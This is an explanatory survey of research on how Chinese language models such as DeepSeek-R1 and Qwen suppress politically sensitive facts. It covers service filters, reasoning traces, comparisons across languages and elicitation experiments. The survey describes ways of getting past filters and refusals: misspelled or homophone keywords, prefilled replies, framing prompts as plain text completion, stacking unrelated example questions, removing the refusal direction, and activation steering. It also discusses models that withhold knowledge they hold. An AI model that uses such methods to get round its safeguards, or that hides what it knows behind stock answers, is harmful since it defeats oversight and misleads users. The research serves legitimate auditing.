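A filter only removes text, so any words it deletes must have come from the model. If they include a correct detail that was neither in the question nor in a page the model had just read, the detail came from the model's weights. Deletion by a filter is the simplest kind of suppression, in which the model answers a plain question and separate software hides the answer.

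But someone has to check that the deleted text was true. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, their computer received a correct reply naming Xi Jinping, while the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content. A filter triggered by a name alone will delete false accounts as well as accurate ones. Meyer and Li mostly describe the subject and tone of what they saw and give few names or dates that a reader could check. Ablove and colleagues have published their recorded traffic, so anyone can check the answers in it.

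The services' underlying models also refused some questions on their own, but a question that drew such a refusal did so in about three out of five runs. When asked in Chinese why Qin Gang, the former foreign minister, had lost his post, Qwen called it a normal rotation of officials in one run and cited reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. Someone who had asked only once might have concluded that Qwen could give only the official version.

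### Where the facts may have come from a search

A deleted answer is weaker evidence of what a model's weights contain if the model had searched the web. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test on 17 November 2026 in which testers asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The interface displayed the model's reasoning as it was generated. The model's search found 29 results, and it opened five pages, including a newspaper report and an academic article. It had begun to summarise them, noting that the internet regulator's clean-up campaigns target "extreme feminism", when all of this vanished and much the same apology appeared as in January 2025. The deleted information was accurate, but the model had just read it in those pages. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology they had never learned when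 the prompt included the relevant passage.

Search gave DeepSeek access to sources that people in mainland China can't open. Ablove and colleagues recorded 33 searches that returned Wikipedia, and DeepSeek then blocked 28 of the answers, which may have drawn on Wikipedia.

Search can't account for all the deletions, though. DeepSeek skipped search for 84% of the questions that passed the first filter, and the service still deleted 11.7% of the answers that the model wrote without it. Ablove and colleagues report that switching search off avoids the blocks that follow a search, and that the underlying models give the same answers. Both findings suggest that the models drew on knowledge in their weights. Neither Meyer nor Li mentions whether search was on, so their examples are weaker evidence than they first appear.

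Ablove and colleagues bypassed the filters on questions and answers for every question those filters had blocked. They misspelled the sensitive words in the question or replaced them with Chinese words that sound the same, and told the model to use substitutes for other words in its answer. This method is less useful as a test of knowledge because experts chose the substitutes by listing words that a good answer was likely to contain, so the prompt could give away some of the facts.

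Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* reports similar deletions from tests in November 2025, which used questions about labour rights in traditional Chinese. DeepSeek let through a passage about factory-wide strikes but deleted one about independent unions with links between factories. The testers inferred that one system drafts the reply and another judges its meaning. The traffic data fit the idea of two separate systems, but eight months earlier Ablove and colleagues had found a simpler filter than one that judges meaning. Every question it rejected contained a combination of keywords that was enough to trigger it. Both findings may be right, because the services change often. Gazzetta also concludes that the filter leaves the model's knowledge intact. That is plausible, but the blocked passages it quotes are mostly arguments about power, which a model can produce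 without having stored any particular fact.

### R1 without the service

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so researchers can test the model without a service filter or search. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions for this purpose. They derived 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that the news site China Digital Times had archived. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these topics, and many more came from posts on Reddit and Twitter. Naseh and colleagues dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful, because R1 might refuse it for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. They then kept only the 10,030 questions that R1 censored.

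R1 censored 100% of the set by construction. For a fairer measure, Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions on each topic. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the 96 topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign that ended in famine.

R1 answered 97.3% of the 10,030 questions with the official narrative, often in stock phrases about the Communist Party and national reunification, and refused the other 2.7%. It normally writes a reasoning trace of some length between two markers before it replies, but in both cases it wrote the markers with nothing between them.

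A fixed reply with no reasoning seems to be an automatic response to certain questions. It depended on the form of the request, since R1 summarised and translated sensitive articles without any sign of censorship. The rate of censorship also varied by language when Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 questions, from 99.6% in Chinese to 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Training a small Qwen model to respond this way about Taiwan took only 30 examples. These results suggest that training added the censorship on top of whatever R1 had learned. They don't show how much it had learned, because the articles supplied the facts and nobody checked the Farsi answers for accuracy.

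### What the reasoning contains

R1 does not normally write out its reasoning on these subjects. Asked what happened at the Tiananmen Square protests, DeepSeek would reply that it wasn't sure how to approach such questions and suggest mathematics or coding instead. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) started the reasoning trace with "I know this." and let R1 continue. It then described students and workers who gathered in 1989 to demand free speech, democracy and an end to corruption, followed by the declaration of martial law, the use of troops, casualties in the thousands among protesters and soldiers, and the subsequent arrests and censorship.

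The three words contain no facts about 1989, but they assert that the model has knowledge, which might prompt a model without it to make something up. R1 could have guessed the troops and the arrests from other crackdowns, but it is unlikely to have guessed the year. It was also correct about martial law and the presence of workers. This is one example, although Naseh and colleagues later used a similar opening to get R1 to reason about nearly all of their questions.

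Rager and Bau also began R1's reasoning trace with a statement that its training forbade certain subjects, and R1 produced a list headed by Tiananmen, Falun Gong and Tibetan independence. They caution that they don't understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour. Any model trained on text about Chinese censorship could produce a similar list, so it is poor evidence of what DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid. But it suggests that R1's training data covered these subjects and their censorship.

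QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, clearly refused only 13 of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions when they ran it themselves. Most of the 13 were about June 1989. Alibaba's web version of the same model was much stricter. The paper prints in full one refusal to a user who asked for a summary of what happened in Tiananmen Square. QwQ's reasoning trace includes the mourning for Hu Yaobang in April 1989, the declaration of martial law in May and the crackdown of 3 to 4 June, with a disputed number of deaths. It then contains a statement that the model can't discuss politically sensitive topics and a plan for a reply without "specific numbers or controversial details". The reply doesn't mention Hu or any date.

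Here the model's reasoning contains facts that its answer leaves out. The reasoning mentions Hu Yaobang, a name too specific to be a guess and absent from the question as printed. The reasoning also refers to the word "Deepseek", which the printed question lacks, so the original question may have been longer. This model had knowledge of Tiananmen Square, even if other Qwen models have lost it.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for the same gap on a larger scale. In early 2025 they used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics as a social issue in China. These topics also came from the China Digital Times archive. Four prompts returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back blank. For the rest, Qiu and colleagues calculated a relevance score, 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic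 words in the trace), where the topic words are those in the prompt. The score was zero for 72 topics, about 11%, meaning the trace contained at least one topic word and the answer contained none. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, scored zero.

These 72 answers look like evasion, but they are weaker evidence of what R1 knows than QwQ's one refusal is. A trace gets credit for every topic word it contains, so a trace that only restated the question and planned how to avoid it would get full credit.

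In a second comparison, which was not limited to the words of the prompt, Qiu and colleagues gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek had used in training R1, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 ought to have given. On topics about particular events, the word for "fact" or "evidence" appeared in V3's version but not in R1's 58 times, and "transparency" 52 times. On broader topics, "government" was missing from R1's version 66 times. These omissions would fit a model that holds back political substance, but the word for "dimension" or "perspective", which is hardly sensitive, was missing more often than any of these words. V3 also has its own style and itself censored about 13% of Naseh and colleagues' questions, so it is an unreliable standard for what R1 left out.

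Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored almost every topic, while Qiu and colleagues found censorship on about one in eight. Naseh and colleagues tested the full model, and the distilled versions censored at most 0.3% of the questions in that study, so Qiu and colleagues are wrong to suggest that the higher figure came from distilled versions. A more likely explanation is that the studies counted different things. An answer that names the topic and then recites the government's position is censored by Naseh and colleagues' definition but not by Qiu and colleagues' test. The wording of the prompts may also matter. DeepSeek's interface may start the reasoning differently from a local copy, which could explain why Qiu and colleagues got reasoning traces for nearly every topic.

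### When the reasoning repeats the official line

Some reasoning traces contain no suppressed facts. In February 2026, Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in traditional Chinese and English through a third-party interface. R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, and its reasoning took the same position as its answers. One trace contained the claim that Taiwan had been "an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times", and another emphasized the need to convey the One China principle accurately.

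The score measures political stance more than knowledge. Ko, who sits in Taiwan's parliament, failed any answer that contained phrases such as "One China principle" or didn't acknowledge the island's self-government. When asked who the president of Taiwan is, a model could give the right name and still fail. The test also had only ten questions, and a hosted interface may add its own filters or instructions. Still, the traces give reason to doubt that a model's visible reasoning will contain the truth when its answer doesn't.

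These traces don't prove loss either. A model's trace and answer come from the same weights, and training in an official account can shape both. Slocum and colleagues' models likewise kept asserting their implanted falsehoods when they reasoned at length. In January 2025, Li saw an English answer about Taiwan before it was deleted. It described the island as operating like an independent state, with its own government and army. That answer makes ignorance a less likely explanation for R1's score, but it doesn't show what R1 stores, because DeepSeek's service may have used a different model or a web search to produce it.

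A trace can also be an unfaithful record of how the model reached its answer, omitting what determined the answer or including reasons that played no part. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses QwQ's trace to explain why it refused, since the refusal may have been all but certain before the trace mentioned sensitivity. It is much less of a problem for the claim that QwQ stores Hu Yaobang's name, because QwQ produced the name without getting it from the prompt, whether or not the name influenced the answer. For judging what a model knows, a trace is more text to search for correct details that the prompt didn't supply.

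An empty reasoning trace cannot show whether a model knows the facts and has learned to skip straight to a stock reply, or has learned the stock reply and little else about the subject. R1 turned out to know the facts about Tiananmen, since it needed only three words from Rager and Bau to give the year, the martial law and the protesters' demands.

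## Comparisons across models and languages

Most tests of Chinese models record only final answers, not deleted drafts or reasoning traces. Testers can still learn something about what a model stores by comparing its answers with another model's answers to the same questions, or with its own answers in another language. Pan and Xu (2026) made both comparisons in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

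In June 2023 Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions in Chinese, each asking the model to "please tell me about" a subject. They took the subjects from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. The subjects range from Tank Man and Falun Gong to a 2013 protest in a village in Xiamen. Pan and Xu put the questions to nine models, some in 2023 and some in 2025. They held 100 conversations with each model (fewer with Ernie Bot) and asked every question once per conversation, in random order. They also tested every model except Ernie Bot in English.

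A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". It counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the right answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, with a range where two runs of the same model differed.

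| Model | Country | Refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 21–23% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | US | 3% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | US | 2% | 10–11% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1% | Not measured |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 6–7% |

The two groups differ clearly on refusals but overlap on accuracy, where only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek stand out. However, the inaccuracy figures seem to be shares of all replies, including refusals, so a model that often refuses has fewer chances to be wrong. If they are, about a third of the answers DeepSeek gave were completely inaccurate, compared with a fifth of BaiChuan's and a tenth of ChatGLM's. The automatic accuracy scores matched human judgments 83% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

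Pan and Xu also treat short answers as a sign of censorship, but this evidence is weaker because DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's once they excluded refusals.

### Whether training text explains the gap

Chinese models learn partly from the Chinese internet, where decades of censorship have removed a lot of material, especially about protests. Pan and Xu accept that this leaves gaps in what the models know, but they argue that it can't explain the whole difference between Chinese and other models.

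If missing Chinese text caused the refusals, a Chinese model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. This is good evidence that something besides Chinese-language text drives the refusals. It is weaker evidence about what the models know, because the comparison measures refusals, not accuracy, and because developers can filter English documents too. The list of refusal phrases also includes "I do not know", so an honest admission of ignorance would count as a refusal.

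The other reason comes from 30 questions that Pan and Xu classed as less sensitive, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, Deng Xiaoping, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap between Chinese and other models shrank. If the cause were weaker technology, different customers or the general style of Chinese writing, the gap should have been similar on every subject.

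That argument counts against general causes, but not against gaps in the training data on particular subjects. Pan and Xu chose the 30 by their own judgement and then checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them, so the 30 are subjects that the censored Chinese internet covers. A model trained on the censored internet, but not trained to avoid any subject, would also do well on those 30 and badly on many of the others.

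One isolated example is clearer evidence of suppression. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because there are inscriptions praising Mao nearby. DeepSeek almost certainly had information about Mutianyu, which is one of the most visited parts of the wall.

Two later studies used requests that a model could carry out with little or no knowledge of censored events. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also tended to refuse requests to help mobilise people, even peacefully and in support of the government. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts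 about claims supplied in the prompt. All the Chinese models except Zhipu's GLM 5.2 complied less often when the claim was factually grounded but critical of China than when it was a harmless political one, by 55 to 78 percentage points.

When a model declines to repeat a claim that the user has just supplied, missing knowledge can't be the reason. These models avoid certain subjects whether or not they have learned the facts.

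Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and compares models that differ in many other ways, so they don't claim to have shown that regulation causes the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, predates the interim measures of August 2023. This is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness just as well. Liu and colleagues found that the average gap in political refusals between countries depends on which models are compared. This is plausible, since refusal rates range from 10% to 60% across four Chinese models.

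Pan and Xu also reached the models through APIs, so the operators' own software may have produced some of the refusals. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differed consistently from those of a mostly Western group of models, while those of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. This is hard to reconcile with the heavy censorship that Naseh and colleagues found in R1's published weights, though Amazon's set-up may have differed in a way that affected the answers.

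### The same model in two languages

Comparing a model with itself removes most of these complications, because the company, the training data and the weights stay the same. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested nine small open-weight models this way. The 32 English questions covered eight topics in four tones, from neutral to provocative. Each was paired with a question about a Western event, such as the 1970 Kent State University shootings for Tiananmen. The 16 Chinese questions used only the two harshest tones.

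GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model from Zhipu, answered all 32 English questions accurately and in detail, including the provocative ones about Tiananmen. It refused three or four of the 16 Chinese questions (Frank's tables give different counts). The refusals were on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, and its other Chinese answers leaned towards the official narrative.

A language model uses the same weights for every language, so the facts in GLM-Z1's English answers are still stored when it refuses a Chinese question about the same events. GLM-Z1 answered the neutral versions of the questions as well as the provocative ones, which may give away some of the facts. This rules out the loss of the main facts about these subjects.

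It is less clear that political training caused the refusals in Chinese. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that Frank used as a control, also refused nothing in English and three or four of the 16 questions in Chinese. Frank points out that Phi refuses only harsh wording, while Chinese models refuse certain topics even when the wording is neutral. But the Chinese-language set had no neutrally worded questions, so its results can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of wording.

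Other models from non-Chinese developers also answer differently depending on the language. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. One likely reason is the state media in their training text. The most extreme case is the French model Mistral Medium, which Mendès France (2026) asked about the camps in Xinjiang in *Europe, we have a problem*. The model denied the camps' existence in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of ten answers in French and English. Mistral has no obvious reason to train its model to deny the camps. A model can apparently store two accounts of the same events and produce one or the other depending on the language, even if nobody set out to censor it.

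None of this settles whether models lose or only suppress facts found mainly in Chinese text. Journalists and scholars have written extensively in English about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, but far less about the 2009 unrest in the city of Shishou or the death of the village leader Qian Yunhui, both of which are on Pan and Xu's list. If a developer filtered out the Chinese pages about Shishou, the model would probably fail to answer questions about the unrest in either language. But it might also fail in both languages if it had learned the facts from those pages, because post-training could block the Chinese answer and an English question might not retrieve facts learned in Chinese.

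Another Zhipu model, GLM-4-9B, narrows the uncertainty a little. It has the same architecture as GLM-Z1 but different post-training. Human reviewers judged 88% of its Chinese answers to Frank's questions to be accurate and none to be official narrative. If the two models share their pretraining, GLM-Z1 also learned the main facts in a form that questions in Chinese can retrieve, though this comparison provides no evidence about Shishou.

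SpeechMap, a public project that tests what models will discuss, put questions critical of China to the open-weight Qwen3 models in May 2025. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), it found the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English and only patchy censorship in Finnish. If the models lacked the knowledge, their Finnish answers should, if anything, have been the worst, because training data normally contains far less Finnish than Chinese or English. More likely, Alibaba concentrated its post-training on the languages it expected most people to use.

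English answers aren't always more open than Chinese ones. Lingua Sinica describes a test in which Qwen's English answers redirected the user more strongly than its Chinese ones, with statements like those of China's foreign ministry. Finding the official narrative in both languages therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the facts.

### Why counting refusals misleads

A model that stops refusing may look less censored when it has only changed how it censors. Frank had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official narrative). The ratings below exclude refusals.

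| Model | Refusals in English | Refusals in Chinese | Official narrative in Chinese (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) | 6% | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 12.5% | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B (February 2026) | 0% | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% | 3 of 16 | 1.08 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0% | 3 or 4 of 16 | 3.75 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0% | 3 or 4 of 16 | 1.83 |

Qwen3.5 refused least often of the models in the table, but its answers followed the official narrative as closely as the scale allows, and it did not answer neutrally in English either. GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 refused about equally often, but only one of them mostly gave facts. Every model scored close to 1 on the matching questions about Western events, so the models that follow the official narrative aren't simply showing a general habit of defending governments.

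The trend within Qwen rests on very little data. Two models with the same underlying refusal rate would still split four refusals to none, on 16 questions each, about one time in ten. The larger Qwen3.5 model also gave two short stock replies that Gemini tagged as resembling refusals. Frank saw how unreliable small samples are when he screened 46 models. On eight pairs of questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than Western ones, but the difference fell to 9 points on 32 pairs.

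Gemini is also an imperfect judge. In a related exercise, it labelled 43 of 96 answers as political evasion, but a human reader agreed on only 14 of them. It often mistook incomplete answers for evasive ones. Human raters did find the same broad contrast between models, classing 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as official narrative and none of GLM-4's. Nobody made that check for Qwen3.5, so its perfect 5.00 is best read as "very high".

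DeepSeek's models show a similar change on a larger set of questions. In June 2025, the research group China Media Project examined SpeechMap's results for 50 sensitive questions. A language model had classified the answers as complete, evasive or refused. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, the first version of R1 (January 2025) to 30%, and the 28 May update, R1-0528, to 2%. Nearly all of the update's other answers were evasive, typically repeating stock government phrases about Tibet or the "Chinese dream". In English, the update was slightly more open than the original R1.

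This sequence is some of the best behavioural evidence for suppression. According to China Media Project, DeepSeek built both versions of R1 on V3, so filtering the pretraining text can't explain why complete answers nearly disappeared in Chinese. Something in later training must have caused the drop, and the English answers suggest that it left much of the knowledge in place. R1-0528 also evaded questions on subjects that Chinese censors have no reason to erase. It gave details of Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University when asked in English, but when asked in Chinese it replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. However, answers that SpeechMap classes as "complete" aren't necessarily accurate, so the percentages measure openness more directly than knowledge.

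By autumn 2026, testers were finding large differences between Chinese models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, used hundreds of questions in five languages. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. However, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations and human rights organisations. Chinese models generally gave less favourable answers about China when told they were running at a company in the United States. That instruction contains no facts about China, so any facts it brought out were already in the model.

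The models still often repeat the official narrative. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. Only 17% to 41% of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), and the rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. The company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of Qwen's 113 answers on sensitive subjects to be censored, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. These figures don't show how many of the censored answers conceal something the model knows.

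CBS News reported that Qwen's answers don't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, but the model's weights could still contain a complete record of those protests.

### What a false answer can mean

When a question in Pan and Xu's study introduced Liu Xiaobo as a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, one of the Chinese models described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology and international politics. A model with no training data about Liu might well produce this answer, since weapons and diplomacy are reasonable guesses for someone with a peace prize. But a model that had learned the facts about Liu might also produce it if further training had made the true answer very unlikely without putting a fixed official reply in its place. Pan and Xu acknowledge that completely inaccurate answers can come from either blocking or having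 little training data on the subject.

Their other examples sound more deliberate but are just as ambiguous. One model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another described Chinese internet censorship as lawful management and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Post-training could have taught both replies to a model that had the relevant knowledge, but a model trained only on state media could have given them because it lacked that knowledge.

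DeepSeek's error rate is some evidence for concealment rather than lost knowledge. DeepSeek was the newest and most capable of the four Chinese models, so it should have known the most, yet it was the least accurate. Stricter filtering of its training data could also explain this, but because R1's answers contain stock phrases, the simpler explanation is that it was trained to repeat the official line.

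Frank's human raters found factual errors in 22% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers and 19% of those from Phi-4-mini, which is about half its size. The rates of official narrative differed much more, at 94% for Qwen and 9% for Phi. Some of Qwen's factual errors may therefore be ordinary mistakes of a small model rather than effects of censorship, even though they are mixed in with an account that its developer wanted it to give.

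Pan and Xu asked about Liu in only one way, but their public data also cover Charter 08, the democracy manifesto he helped write. If the model that called Liu a Japanese scientist correctly named him as a co-author when the charter question came first in a conversation, it already had that fact when it gave the wrong answer.

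## Experiments that get censored models to answer

Pan and Xu asked every model the same plain questions. Casademunt and colleagues asked the same models one list of questions in many ways, changing the instructions, the format, the text before the question and sometimes the models' weights. They wanted to see which changes would bring out facts that a plain question did not.

### Building the test

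Casademunt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, 960 in all. The topics included Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Falun Gong, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, the Great Leap Forward, COVID and Xi Jinping. They told GPT-5.2 to ask about well-known aspects of each topic and mostly avoid naming it outright, since the name alone might trigger a refusal. Qwen3-32B then answered every question five times. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, scored each answer from 0 to 100, with 0 for falsehoods, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, two to ten from each topic. They tuned their techniques on ten of these and tested them on the other 90.

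Because a refusal scored 50, the list consists mainly of questions that Qwen3-32B answers falsely. Casademunt and colleagues intended this because they expected a list of refused questions to be too easy, since removing a model's ability to refuse would largely solve it.

The researchers also needed a list of true facts to compare the censored models' answers with. They put each question 20 times to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that gives uncensored answers on these topics. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each claim was correct. A claim stayed on the list only if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. That left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the list includes the facts that he helped draft Charter 08 and that Charter 77, a Czechoslovak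 manifesto, inspired it.

Each technique then produced ten answers to each question. Gemini compared every answer with every fact on the list and recorded whether the answer stated the fact, left it out or contradicted it. In the pooled results, a fact counts as stated if the ten answers state it more often than they contradict it, and as never mentioned if all ten leave it out.

The main tests used two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The second has a quarter as many parameters and writes a reasoning trace even when the tester tries to turn reasoning off.

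### The techniques and why they might work

The simplest technique is to put an instruction such as "Be completely honest" before the conversation. The tester hopes that the model's training to follow instructions will outweigh its training to censor.

Several other techniques start from the observation that post-training teaches censorship in one setting, the model's own reply to a user in a chat. With a prefill, the tester writes the first words of that reply, where a refusal would normally begin, and lets the model continue. Casademunt and colleagues made these openings by turning the question into a statement. For a question about how human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees, the opening was "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees".

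In plain text completion, the tester leaves out the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so the model continues a document, as it did in pretraining. In this experiment, the document was an invented transcript in which a "censored Chinese AI system" dodges the question, followed by a comment explaining that the Communist Party approves of this answer and that a more objective system would have replied differently. The document ends with "Unbiased AI:", and the model writes the rest.

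Testers can also have the model write the user's next message, on the theory that post-training shaped only what the model says as an assistant. They might start that message with "No," to suggest a user who objects to the official narrative and is about to explain why.

Casademunt and colleagues put 16 unrelated questions and answers before the sensitive question. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that asks, for instance, what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The answers were correct ones that the same model had given. Models tend to continue patterns, so a run of frank, correct answers might lead the model to answer the sensitive question the same way.

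The remaining techniques change the model itself. Honesty fine-tuning trains it on conversations, none of them about China, in which an assistant admits its own failings. The training set that worked best was adapted from *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), where it was used to train a kind of second personality that reviews a model's answers and reports hidden misconduct. In the adapted version, an assistant with hidden instructions gives a reply, the user asks whether that reply was fully honest and unbiased, and the assistant gives a frank assessment. One of these assistants is a language coach instructed to care only about test scores and to hide this. The hope is that the habit of disclosure spreads to subjects the training didn't cover.

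A more targeted method is to remove the refusal direction. Researchers compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which they differ, and delete it from the weights. The model then refuses almost nothing. Casademunt and colleagues used versions of both models that others had already modified this way. They also tried activation steering, adding a vector associated with truthfulness to the model's activations as it wrote.

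### What the two Qwen models revealed

The table gives the pooled results for ten answers per question. The standard errors are mostly between two and four percentage points.

| Technique | Qwen3-32B: facts stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Honesty instruction | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
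| Prefill | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Completing the user's turn | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Plain text completion | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Unrelated examples | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Activation steering | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |

Without any special technique, Qwen3-32B gives more than two-thirds of the facts when asked a plain question ten times, though it mixes them with falsehoods. Four quite different methods each raise this share to about 85%, and the differences between them are too small to be meaningful.

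Facts are much harder to elicit from the smaller model. Ten plain answers together contained about 26% of the facts, compared with 73% after training on the honesty data. The share in a single answer rose proportionally more, from 14% to 52%. The honesty instruction barely helped this model and nearly doubled its refusal rate, from 18% to 35%.

Removing the refusal direction from the smaller model cut refusals from 18% of answers to under 1%, but the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45% to 58%. The official narrative seems to have replaced many of the refusals. In this model, then, whatever produces the refusals is at least partly separate from whatever produces the false account.

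Prefill has the same weakness, because the model can complete the tester's sentence by either confirming or denying the claim. The prefilled answer to a question about restrictions on Tibetan Buddhist practice mentioned the restrictions "reported by human rights groups" and broke off after "are". In one answer the smaller model continued with "not accurate" and then contradicted 22 of the facts on the list. A better opening might have drawn out more of the facts, but a longer opening also increases the risk that the tester supplies the answer.

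Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of the best techniques interfere with the censorship rather than make the models more honest. When they replaced the 16 correct answers with random chat, Qwen3-32B's honesty still improved noticeably. Post-training may have covered mostly single questions, so a long conversation may take the model outside the situation in which it learned to censor. However, the effect peaked at 16 examples and was weaker at 32.

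### Larger models

Casademunt and colleagues then tried plain text completion and prompting with unrelated examples on three much larger open-weight models. They left out the methods that change weights or activations because the models were too big.

| Model | Plain question | Plain text completion | Unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
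| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

The figures are again the share of facts stated across ten pooled answers. R1-0528, the update that gave complete answers to only 2% of SpeechMap's sensitive questions in Chinese, was tested here in English. When asked plainly, it stated about a quarter of the facts and never mentioned about half. When the prompt began with 16 questions about popular misconceptions, it stated 92% and left out 4%. In one answer about Islam in Xinjiang, it cited satellite images of demolished mosques from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a detail it is unlikely to have guessed.

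R1's reasoning traces suggest how the examples worked. R1 often wrote that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, then treated the sensitive question as another one. A trace can be wrong about what drove an answer, but these traces agree with the experimental results.

### What failed

Both Qwen models were less informative when made to complete the user's turn than when asked a plain question. This was a surprise, because the technique had worked in earlier studies on models with artificial secrets. One of these, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), trained models to use a particular piece of knowledge while pretending not to have it. The smaller Qwen model tended to break off after a few words. Qwen3-32B finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was usually as censored as its normal answers.

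Sparse autoencoders did no better. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of simpler features, which researchers can label by looking at the text that activates each one. When someone asks about 4 June, a feature for tanks might activate even if the answer never mentions them. Casademunt and colleagues labelled the features using text without any sensitive Chinese subjects, so that the labels couldn't reveal the suppressed facts. Nearly all the features reflected words already in the text. A few looked more promising. A question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad raise awareness activated a feature for handing out leaflets, which they often do. That is suggestive, but nobody could reconstruct a suppressed fact from it. Adding random noise to the activations, which had occasionally revealed hidden information in earlier studies,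 also achieved very little.

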